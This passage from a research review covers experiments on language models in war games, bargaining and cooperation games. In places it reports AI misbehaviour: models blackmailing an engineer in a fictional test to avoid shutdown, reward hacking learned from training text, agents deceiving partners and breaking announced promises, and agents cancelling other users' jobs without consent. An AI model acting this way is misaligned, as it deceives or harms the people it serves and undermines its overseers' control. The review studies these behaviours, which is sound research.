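The model sometimes continued familiar texts in the space for its private reasoning, but these texts had little to do with what it did next. It once wrote the opening text of *Star Wars*, about a civil war and a stolen plan for a superweapon, and then proposed a defence agreement and peace talks. Another time it addressed Morpheus, a character in *The Matrix*. It wrote "I just want to have peace in the world" before one full nuclear attack.

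The high nuclear rate may therefore reflect near-random choices more than a learned pattern of escalation. A model choosing at random from the 27 actions would pick each one about 3.7% of the time, not far below GPT-4-Base's nuclear rate of about 7%. In the scenario with no prior incident, GPT-4-Base's average escalation score was 19.10, slightly below GPT-3.5's 20.87. GPT-4-Base also received a shorter record of past events than the other models, but shortening the record made no significant difference for the three other models the researchers tested.

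The comparison with GPT-4 is more informative, since GPT-4 is the same model with assistant training. It never took a violent action in the same scenario. Later training could suppress whatever the model had learned about war in pretraining. This also helps explain why models presumably trained on much of the same public text behave so differently from one another.

### Changing what models read

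The best way to test the hypothesis is to change the training text and measure what happens. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for writing about AI. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on slightly different collections of text. The first collection was ordinary web text, and the second left out most writing about AI. The other two included invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one of these collections and well in the other.

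They then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with a responsible option and a tempting but harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option before any assistant training.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
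| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents the models read clearly changed their choices. Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and only the good examples affected scenarios that the documents didn't cover. The benefit also persisted after assistant training. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the harmful option 34% of the time, while the model trained on good examples chose it 9% of the time. The model trained on bad examples ended up less harmful than the ordinary one, although bad examples had a lasting effect when the researchers added them late in training.

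If the same holds for war, Panda and Reddie are right to ask for more writing about restraint, and there is less reason to remove Schelling and Kahn from the training data. But Tice and colleagues generated almost 15 million documents, far more than strategists could write, so it would be easier for developers to add such texts themselves. Adding good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After assistant training, models made harmful choices 15.2% of the time with the late examples and 13.2% with examples throughout.

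Models can learn a behaviour from texts that discuss it without showing it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which training a model on documents about reward hacking led to reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Training on scholarly analysis of escalation might similarly lead models to escalate, even if the scholars disapprove of it.

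In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, provide evidence that a model's behavior can depend on the genre a prompt resembles. They investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, had not prepared them for such a situation, so the model treated the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and acted as an AI in that story would. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

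Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to address blackmail. This fits the imitation hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because training can work by giving a model better principles, whatever caused the bad behaviour. A different set of training examples, in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, almost eliminated misconduct in these tests without any stories.

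These experiments don't bear directly on conflict between agents, because no rival could retaliate and the texts were about AI systems rather than states in a crisis. But researchers could use the same method to study conflict. They could take one partly trained model, train one copy on extra documents about how crises escalate and another on documents about how they end peacefully, and then give both the same assistant training. If each copy played a war game against itself and the first escalated more often, what models read would be a cause of escalation. If the difference disappeared whenever the payoffs clearly favoured peace, what they read would matter only when incentives were weak or unclear.

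### Copying a strategist or thinking like one

The behaviour of recent models doesn't fit the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which models ignore payoffs altogether. All four models that Chupilkin tested were at least as likely to attack when they knew when the game would end as when they didn't, which is what theory predicts. Singh and colleagues entered language models in a tournament against 240 established strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models did at least as well as the best of these, such as tit for tat, and adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent changed its strategy.

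But textbooks describe all of this, including tit for tat and why players should defect early when they know which round is last. A model that had learned to imitate a good strategist would change its moves with the payoffs, so in a well-known game, successful imitation and reasoning can lead to the same choice.

To separate them, we need games in which theory and human habit disagree. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) uses one with two players, Row and Column. Row chooses Top or Bottom, and Column chooses Left or Right. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

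| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

The 8 makes Top look attractive to Row. But if Row chose Top more than half the time, Column would do better by always choosing Right. In equilibrium, Row therefore chooses Top half the time, however large the prize for Top, and Column chooses Left only one time in eight. In a 2001 experiment by Goeree and Holt, however, 96% of people in Row's position chose Top. All six models that Foster tested in 2026 chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their answers when they could reason first.

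So the models responded to payoffs, but as people do rather than as equilibrium requires. They may have learned this from human writing, but they could also have taken the shortcut of assuming that Column chooses at random. A player who assumes this expects 4.5 from Top and 1.5 from Bottom, and would prefer Top without imitating people.

The experiment also shows that models can be sensitive to wording without imitating what they have read. When Foster reduced the 8 to 2, Row had no obvious reason to prefer either action, and every model chose whichever action the prompt listed first at least 96% of the time. The actions were named with neutral letters, so no story or strategy text could have suggested the choice.

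Unfamiliar games are another way to separate recall from reasoning. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos gave their models 48 randomly generated games with neutral labels, the best model came close to an equilibrium in 42% of them and Llama-3-70B in none. These older models evidently couldn't work out good strategies without familiar cues. Newer models might do much better. If they did, but still escalated in unfamiliar crises where escalation didn't benefit them, that would seriously weaken both explanations.

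Computers can contribute to escalation without imitating text. Rivera and colleagues cite research on much older war games, in which heavy use of computers made nuclear war more likely, though those computers had not been trained on writing about strategy. In League and Dawson's simulated nuclear crisis, the AI players avoided war until one side received an explicit goal.

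## Does the escalation come from the model or from the game?

The designer of a war game decides what the players want, how they win, which moves they can make and how much time they have. Any of these choices could cause escalation. Players have nothing to bargain over if their goals rule out compromise, and restraint loses if harsher moves score more points. Listing a nuclear strike among the available moves reminds players of that option every turn, and a deadline lets them make their last move without fear of retaliation. If features like these explain the results of the war games, the results are weak evidence that the models have an escalation bias, meaning a tendency to choose harsher actions whatever game they play.

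### A border crisis in three versions

League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, make the most direct case that the escalation comes from the game. In their simulation, AI players led two nuclear-armed countries whose long border dispute had become a military crisis. The players set their own aims and made free-form moves instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, though there were nuclear demonstrations.

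League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The players avoided war again, this time without any demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the crisis turned into a nuclear war.

A rational player could respond to such an instruction by escalating. In the earlier dispute over 100 units, any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than a fight. Now suppose A's instructions lead it to treat anything less than the full 100 as worthless. A fight is still worth 50 to A, but every compromise is worth nothing. B expects 30 from fighting, so it won't hand over everything. That leaves no bargaining range, so A fights even though it has no bias towards harsh actions.

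League and Dawson offer their explanation only as a hypothesis, because they ran each version only a few times. Even if half of all games led to war, three peaceful games in a row would happen one time in eight. Payne also gave his models both a goal and a menu of moves, and League and Dawson can't tell which of these two differences from their own game mattered. Rivera and colleagues also combined assigned goals with a menu.

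Comparing League and Dawson's own versions is more useful. The moves seem to have been free-form throughout, and if so, players can reach nuclear war without choosing from a menu. But the third version both gave Red an explicit goal and discouraged compromise. Another version, with an instruction to find a settlement that both countries could accept, would separate these two changes. League and Dawson also don't report whether Red still had its extra weapons in the third version.

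Free-form moves create a further problem because a referee has to decide what each move achieves. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists "escalation-through-adjudication" among the ways a war game can fail when the referee is a language model. The referee's description of a move becomes a fact in the simulated world, so a referee that exaggerates attacks could cause a war that neither player intended.

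League and Dawson propose an experiment to find the source of the escalation. Researchers would keep the model version and scenario fixed while varying whether moves are free-form or chosen from a menu, and whether the players or the game set the goals. This would take a few hundred runs. With 100 runs of each combination, a difference of 20 percentage points between two combinations would be unlikely to arise by chance.

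| Where escalation is common | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Only when the game sets the goals | The goals |
| Only when the moves come from a menu | The menu |
| Only when the game does both | The combination |
| In all four versions | The model, or the scenario they share |

### What Payne's rules rewarded

In Payne's nuclear tournament, the side that took the harsher action gained territory, and territory decided the winner. A player that cared only about territory therefore had a reason to choose the harsher action whatever its opponent did. The only counterweights were the damage to its own forces and a limit on what threats against cities could gain. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that aggression was correlated with winning.

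This rule makes some of Payne's conclusions partly circular. GPT-5.2 usually held back in games without a deadline, and Payne takes its defeats in those games as confirmation of the theory that rivals exploit states that show restraint. But under his rule, a side that held back while its opponent escalated automatically lost territory. He also finds it significant that a larger nuclear arsenal didn't help GPT-5.2 win, but the rule mainly compared how harsh the two sides' actions were, so a larger arsenal gave little direct advantage.

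However, the scoring rule predicts more escalation than Payne found. Players that cared only about territory should have moved quickly towards the top of the ladder, at 1000. GPT-5.2's average action without a deadline was 78, roughly a full conventional assault. With a deadline, its average was between 180 and 200, slightly above moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. The other two models' averages were in the same range with and without a deadline. The models never saw these numbers, so they may not have known exactly what the rule rewarded, but they may also have had some reluctance of their own to escalate.

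The menu of options could explain some of the nuclear signalling. Ten of the 30 options were at the nuclear level, so a player choosing at random would pick one of them a third of the time. The models picked one at least 41% of the time. They never chose any of the eight concessions, which a random player would choose 27% of the time. The menu can't explain that, though the scoring rule might.

Payne also assigned one state the role of aggressor in every game. Claude once gave "My role as aggressor" as a reason to press its advantage, much as Red may have responded to its instruction in League and Dawson's third version. In each turn's prompt, Payne also instructed the model to compare its action with the move it expected from its opponent. The model had to explain why a milder action made sense given the balance of territory and forces, or why it accepted the risk of matching or exceeding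 the expected move.

### Accidents and deadlines

Payne's accident rule could only make an action harsher. The forum post argues that a fair test of uncertainty would have included errors in both directions. The accidents affected about 7% of all choices. Accidents led to full nuclear war in two games, which ended at once, so the model had no chance to explain or correct the accident. But the rule applied only to actions already at the nuclear level, so it can't explain why the models reached that level, though it could have exaggerated how far they went afterward.

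The effect of the deadlines is harder to assess because each deadline was tied to a particular scenario. Payne acknowledges this but still thinks time pressure is the more likely cause, because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. But the scenarios with deadlines also warned of national destruction, total loss or a major strategic defeat.

Payne does mention a better comparison. In earlier games without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 faced the story about an imminent enemy first strike and held back, even though its briefing linked survival to striking first. This suggests the deadline mattered. But he gives no figures for these games, and they are not among the nine games without deadlines that he reports.

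### Payne's defence

Payne anticipates the objection that a Cold War setting primed the models to act out a familiar crisis. He replies that a recognisable setting lets them use what they know, and that each model kept its own style whichever country it played. He adds that the models behaved very differently in the same setting. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, the game between Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat against cities, while GPT-5.2's game against itself never went beyond nuclear signalling.

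These differences show that the setting alone did not determine the outcome, although the comparison rests on single games. They don't show how much the setting increased escalation overall, because every model played in it. To measure that, Payne would need to run games with the same rules and payoffs but no Cold War story.

Chupilkin's attack-or-wait game gives better evidence that both the model and the game matter. The war rate varied widely between models when the game's length was unknown, which allowed different choices. The differences disappeared when a known end gave every model a strong reason to attack.

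### Advice on a single decision

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* makes the broader criticism that abstract scenarios like Payne's reveal little about how real conflicts escalate. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this by using real countries. The researchers asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios, which they expanded into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences. Each model answered every prompt five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

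About half of the scenarios, 76, concern escalation. In each, the model chooses among five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using it, threatening nuclear force, or using it. Across the eight models, the two nuclear options made up between 8% of answers, for ERNIE from the Chinese company Baidu, and 23%, for GLM, another Chinese model. Choosing at random would have produced 40%. Nearly all of the nuclear answers were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers.

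A model that was forceful in a crisis was not always forceful elsewhere, although a general preference for force should have appeared in every area. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. When asked whether a country should pursue nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99% of the time.

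The models also answered the same prompt differently from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek was the least consistent, and 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts with such mixed results. Gemini was the most consistent, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

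The country the model advised had a larger effect than the framing. Averaged over the models, the nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. These differences are not necessarily bias because, as Jensen and colleagues point out, Pakistan's actual policy includes the threat of early nuclear use, and models often took such policies into account.

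To test framing, the researchers added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The rate of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. When the sentences mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's rate changed significantly, rising by 5.4 points.

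Jensen and colleagues also checked whether the menu was forcing the models' choices by repeating a small sample of prompts with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and in 14 of 24 arms control answers, where they always proposed cooperation with conditions. Across all four areas, they rejected the listed options 40 times. In 28 of these cases, at least one of two experts judged that the model's proposed alternative matched its usual answer. Of the other 12 alternatives, eight were more restrained or cooperative than the usual answer and four were more forceful. This suggests that a menu sometimes leaves out milder options, but not that it causes most forceful choices.

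### Why one decision is not a war game

The benchmark measures single recommendations with no rival responding, so it can't show whether two models would provoke each other. It also has no human baseline, so a rate of 23% can't show that a model is more aggressive than an expert.

Even so, the benchmark is useful for interpreting Payne's headline figure. If a player has a 15% chance of choosing a nuclear option on each turn, independently of its other turns, the probability that it does so at least once in a 15-turn game is 1 − 0.85^15, or about 91%. A modest rate per decision can therefore produce nuclear signalling in nearly every game.

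The rates per decision still differ. At least 41% of choices in Payne's tournament were at the nuclear level, compared with 8% to 23% of answers in the benchmark. Compared with a random player, Payne's models chose nuclear options more often and the benchmark's models chose them much less often. His scoring rule and the presence of an opponent may each explain some of this gap. But the two studies also used different stories, different definitions of a nuclear action and mostly different models, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

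### When formatting changes the outcome

Small details of a prompt can also change how agents treat each other. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues had pairs of identical models play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Every prompt described the player as strategic and interested in maximising its payoff, but one version was written in plain prose and another as bullet points with the same meaning.

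This change reduced GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0%. Each player's average payoff fell by 1.48 points per round, in a game where mutual cooperation gives each player 3. So changing the format was enough to produce a conflict that left both players worse off. Across all three formats tested, the largest difference in cooperation rates between any two was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek. Describing the game in terms of morality or risk usually had a smaller effect, at most 19 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 9 or less for the others.

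Interaction between the agents made the effect larger for three of the four models. When GPT-5.2 played against four simple programs, the same change from prose to bullet points shifted its cooperation by an average of 27 points, compared with 75 when it played a copy of itself. The effect also grew by 46 points for Claude Haiku and 29 for Gemini, but shrank by 9 for DeepSeek.

A likely reason is that another LLM agent can respond to a defection by defecting, which gives the first agent a reason to defect again. Three of the four programs couldn't react, because they always cooperated, always defected or moved at random. The experiment therefore shows that the effect depends on the opponent, but not that an LLM opponent always amplifies it more than a program that reacts would.

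These results make it risky to judge by intuition which details matter. For GPT-5.2, sentences about national survival and nuclear strikes raised nuclear recommendations by about 4 points, while bullet-point formatting cut cooperation by 75 points. The tasks are very different, but few people would have guessed which change would matter more. League and Dawson's proposed experiment should therefore include several wordings of each goal, because otherwise an effect of the wording could look like an effect of the goal.

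*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that stronger claims need more robustness checks. A simulation that only suggests a hypothesis needs a few, while one that claims to explain why something happens needs many more. League and Dawson's game only suggests a hypothesis. Payne goes further by suggesting that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 hold back until a deadline overcame its restraint. He calls this explanation a hypothesis, and 21 games are too few to test whether it holds when the wording, story and opponent change.

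### What remains of the escalation bias

The evidence doesn't support the claim that language models escalate regardless of the game. League and Dawson's players found peaceful ways out of two crises, and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently with and without a deadline. The models in the benchmark seldom recommended nuclear use, and those that were forceful in one area of nuclear policy often weren't in another.

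But the game doesn't explain everything. Different models behaved differently under the same rules, both in Chupilkin's experiment and in the benchmark. The agents in Rivera and colleagues' war game also armed themselves, although they couldn't win by taking territory. The cause may be the agents' assigned goals or the training text that Panda and Reddie blame, and the war game doesn't separate the two.

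The evidence still supports a narrower claim. Many models will readily threaten nuclear force in a simulated crisis, though how readily depends on the model, and a strong incentive to attack can make even a restrained model aggressive. It is unclear whether they escalate more than people would with the same goals and rules. The notes to *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (2026), a podcast by McSpadden and Schneider, one of Rivera's co-authors, still describe models as inclined to escalate when the stakes become open-ended.

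Running the same model more times won't show whether the escalation comes from the model or from the game. League and Dawson compare this to repeatedly weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. They suggest comparing models with human players and with mathematically optimal strategies.

### If the goal is to blame

Escalation would still be a concern if the goal turned out to be the main cause, because people give their agents one-sided goals all the time. Red's instruction to settle the dispute on its own terms resembles what a company might tell an agent that handles a legal claim. Payne told Axios, "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but said that models already advise human strategists. A model giving advice gets its goal from the person asking, who may want to know how to win.

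Some one-sided goals are more dangerous than others. In the bargaining experiments, agents that each pursued their own profit usually reached a deal when one was possible, because a smaller profit was still better than none. The danger is greater when an agent's instructions treat partial success as failure. An agent told to accept nothing but full payment, for example, has no reason to compromise, so it can start a fight that its owner would have preferred to settle.

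Developers could therefore miss the problem if they test agents only with neutral goals. League and Dawson's players would have looked safe if testing had stopped after the second version.

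## Which remedies work in tests?

Each explanation of conflict suggests its own remedy, but researchers have tested some of these remedies much more than others.

| Cause | Remedy the theory suggests | Evidence with AI agents | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Let agents prove their strength or limits, on conditions if necessary | Some models reach more deals when they know each other's limits; conditional disclosure exists only in theory | Proof can expose a weak point or lead to very unequal deals |
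| Commitment problems | Repeated contact, reputation, mediators, contracts | Good results in simple games where the experimenter enforces every agreement | The same tools can make threats more credible |
| Security dilemma and spirals | Messages, forgiveness, shared information about accidents | Messages help in stag hunts; nobody has tested a remedy on a true spiral | An aggressor can exploit attempts to reassure it |
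| Incompatible commitments | Further rounds of bargaining, surrogate goals | Models can treat a harmless threat like a real one; no test had an opponent choosing the threat | Agents may risk more clashes or concede more |
| Imitation | Training text and prompts that favour restraint | Prompts reduced escalation in one small model | Agents may neglect their principals' interests |
| The game itself | Goals and rules that leave room for compromise | Players in one simulated crisis avoided war until one received a one-sided goal | Tests with mild goals can hide how agents behave with harsher ones |

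The best evidence concerns commitment problems.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four remedies, which they call mechanisms, across four social dilemmas:

- The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the version used earlier.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets its own price plus 2, and the other gets that same lower price minus 2. Each therefore wants to undercut the other, until both charge 2.
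- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the proceeds. Each gets 10 if they invest and share, and 4 if they do neither.
- In the public goods game, three players decide whether to put a token into a pot, which grows by half before they divide it equally. Each gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played in every possible combination. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points, and the prompts used neutral labels instead of the familiar names of games and actions.

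The prisoner's dilemma shows how each mechanism works. With repetition, the same two players meet again and again. Suppose there is always an 80% chance of another round, as in these experiments, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. If both keep cooperating, player A gets 2 in each round, for an average total of 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10. If A defects now, it gets 3 in this round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 3 + 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 7, so A does better by cooperating. With these payoffs, cooperation can last if the chance of another round is at least 50%.

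With reputation, each player gets a new partner every round and sees how that partner behaved before. If a player defects, its later partners can punish it. But a partner who sees a past defection may not know whether the player was exploiting someone or punishing someone who deserved it. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested two versions. One shows only the partner's recent rounds, and the other also shows the recent rounds of the players that partner had met.

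A mediator chooses a move for any player that delegates to it, using a plan everyone can read. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player that delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by choosing for itself. If B does not delegate, the mediator defects for A, which is A's best move anyway. So A never does worse by delegating than by choosing for itself.

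A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2 points. If B cooperates, A now gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 + 2 = 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, because the two payments cancel out. Cooperating is better in both cases, and would be with any payment above 1 point.

The agents had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each proposed one, all voted, and a contract took effect only if every agent accepted it.

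Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain cooperation in equilibrium. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, rational players can reach that outcome under each mechanism, though repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of further rounds. They also show that the threatened punishments are credible for every mechanism except the simpler form of reputation, meaning that no player would gain by failing to carry them out.

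But universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. If A expects B to reject any contract and defect, A gains nothing by accepting one. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible, but not that agents will cooperate.

### What the models achieved

In the table, 0% is the score when everyone defects and 100% is the score when everyone cooperates. The average weights the four games equally.

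| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | 9% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 2% | 43% | 10% | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's rounds only | 41% | 4% | 67% | 17% | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 89% | 33% | 59% | 99% |
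| Mediators | 83% | 67% | 81% | 47% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 80% | 100% |

Contracts did best overall mostly because of their results in the public goods game, where each agent plays with two others. In the prisoner's dilemma, they did about as well as mediators, and in the trust game repetition did best.

Reputation did poorly because the models did not reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record yet. The fuller record lowered cooperation further, although in theory it should help players distinguish exploitation from punishment.

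The last column shows the estimated result if users kept switching to models that scored better. The models themselves don't change, but the successful ones become more common. This switching spreads defection when there is no mechanism, but leads to nearly full cooperation with repetition, mediators or contracts. Cooperation under these three mechanisms therefore doesn't depend on naive models that more selfish ones would replace.

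Part of the improvement comes from weak players disappearing. GPT-4o achieved only 24% of the possible gain with mediators. It sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

The ranking was very different in the stag hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues added for comparison. Without a mechanism, the models averaged 3.67 points out of 5. The two forms of reputation raised this to 4.96 and 4.89, repetition to 4.79 and mediators to 4.71, but contracts raised it only to 4.33. GPT-4o and Qwen averaged 3.53 with contracts, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models. Hunters who already want to cooperate need only reassurance, while a contract requires them to make a proposal, vote and accept before they can hunt.

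### When talk helps

Tewolde and colleagues did not test cheap talk (non-binding messages) as a mechanism because it can't solve a social dilemma, where each agent gains by defecting whatever the agents tell each other. In a stag hunt, however, agents only need to trust each other, so cheap talk can help.

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four different models play a stag hunt together. Cooperation rose from 0% without messages to 96.7% when each model could send a single word first. Groups made up of two pairs of related models cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages and 100% of the time with messages.

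Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a ten-round public goods game in which the pot was multiplied by 1.6 and players could pay to punish each other. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who announced they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment.

When the pot grew by a factor of 4 instead, messages raised contributions to 100% and payoffs from 457.9 to 480. But if four players share such a pot equally, a contributor gets its whole token back, so there is no dilemma for messages to resolve.

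*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) studied four small open models in 19,200 pairings, across games that included the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Each pair played ten rounds, and in half of the pairings both agents sent a one-sentence message before every move. Messages reduced the rate at which agents changed their action between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%. The share of rounds in which both agents cooperated rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game, and payoffs also rose.

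These gains may have little to do with conflict. Without messages, two of the models usually alternated between their two actions, even in a game where cooperating was best whatever the other player did. The messages may therefore have helped more by correcting this odd pattern in small models than by building trust.

### Do agents keep their word?

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned nine models a public promise in one-round games and then let them act in private. The models broke the promise in 56.6% of scenarios, but they had not chosen these promises, and breaking some of them did no harm to the group.

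In a later experiment, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (*When Agents Lie*, 2026) let groups of five agents write their own announcements over ten rounds. The rate of broken announcements ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in a game about shared effort to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick in a game about a crowded bar. In the games where agents broke their word most, they had usually described the deception in their private plans beforehand.

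Breaking a promise did not always hurt the other agents. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, the Llama agents kept saying they would order the expensive meal but then ordered the cheap one. They averaged 2.99 points, almost the 3 they would have got from full cooperation. The GPT-5.2 agents broke their promises nearly as often, but they all ordered the expensive meal and got 2 points.

In groups of different models, some models treated announcements as commitments while others treated them as non-binding. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A message that reassures a copy of the same model may therefore leave the sender open to exploitation by a different model.

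Written agreements can fail in the same way if nobody enforces them. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), a customer's agent and a supplier's agent negotiated a catering contract and then carried it out over several weeks. LLM agents broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of runs, even when the terms were easy to meet. Direct instructions or institutional incentives to comply cut this to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents also earned considerably less.

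Enforcement makes such agreements more useful. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a board game in which two agents often need each other's coloured chips to reach a goal. An agent could promise to spend chips on its partner's later moves and then break the promise. When the agents were also allowed to write a contract, which a program or a judge model enforced, they could cooperate more successfully than through ordinary trading.

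### Commitments that agents learn to make

Agents can also learn when to commit to a joint plan. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* studies simple programs that learn by trial and error, not language models. In each round, every agent proposes a move for itself, sees the others' proposals, and decides whether to commit to the combined plan. If all commit, the game carries out the plan. Otherwise, each agent acts freely.

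In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, and they defected when a plan failed. They also learned to reject a plan in which they would cooperate while the other defected, so their willingness to cooperate did not make them easy to exploit. Agents that had no way to commit learned to defect against each other.

In another game, one agent could gain 2 in a round only if the other lost 1, so no single-round plan was better for both than acting freely. Agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns, and each averaged 0.5 per round instead of 0.

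The method also worked in public goods games with up to ten agents, which agreed to the combined plan more than 99% of the time. But mutual defection was still an equilibrium, so in some versions the designers had to add a training penalty for proposals that left any agent worse off.

A rival method let learning agents pay each other through contracts, but in the prisoner's dilemma they failed to find a contract both would accept, so both defected. The LLM agents in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments usually found one. A remedy may therefore depend as much on the agents' ability to find a good agreement as on the rules that allow one.

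### One agent for everyone

Another possible remedy is to replace the users' separate agents with one that they all share. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a shared agent with a team in which each user had their own. In its 77 scenarios, users competed for a computing budget, a slot in a software release, a clinic's appointments, or a say in a group order or booking. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, then Claude Sonnet 5.

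| Task and measure | One shared agent | One agent per user, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Software release: share of the best possible value | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |

In group orders and bookings, the shared agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

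Without messages, the teams that shared a computing budget achieved only 7% and 2% of the best possible value. But messages did not always help. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 scored 81.0% without messages and 69.5% with them in the runs that allow a comparison.

These users had competing requests, but none wanted to harm another, and many of the failures were not strategic. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four to sixteen agents, the percentage of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In group orders, an agent often completed the purchase before reading a message that another agent had already sent.

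GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it.

A shared agent may achieve a higher total by dropping one user's least valuable jobs, which that user would not have wanted. The teams' lower total therefore does not prove that they ended in harmful conflict.

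The fixes that worked were specific to the task. In the clinic test, clearer instructions about urgent bookings and following up on information raised success to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, above the shared agent's results. In the group-order test, the researchers reran failed cases and blocked each purchase until the agent had read its messages. With the block, 73.1% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 45.5% when rerun without it.

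Putting one agent in charge of the purchase fixed hardly any more failures than rerunning the test. But in the computing budget test, adding a team leader always helped, and with four or eight users, a leader that ranked jobs by value did better than the shared agent.

### Asking for restraint

People who use a model can also try to make it less aggressive without changing the game. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the eight-nation war game of Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral-7B. They varied the prompt and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words.

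| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
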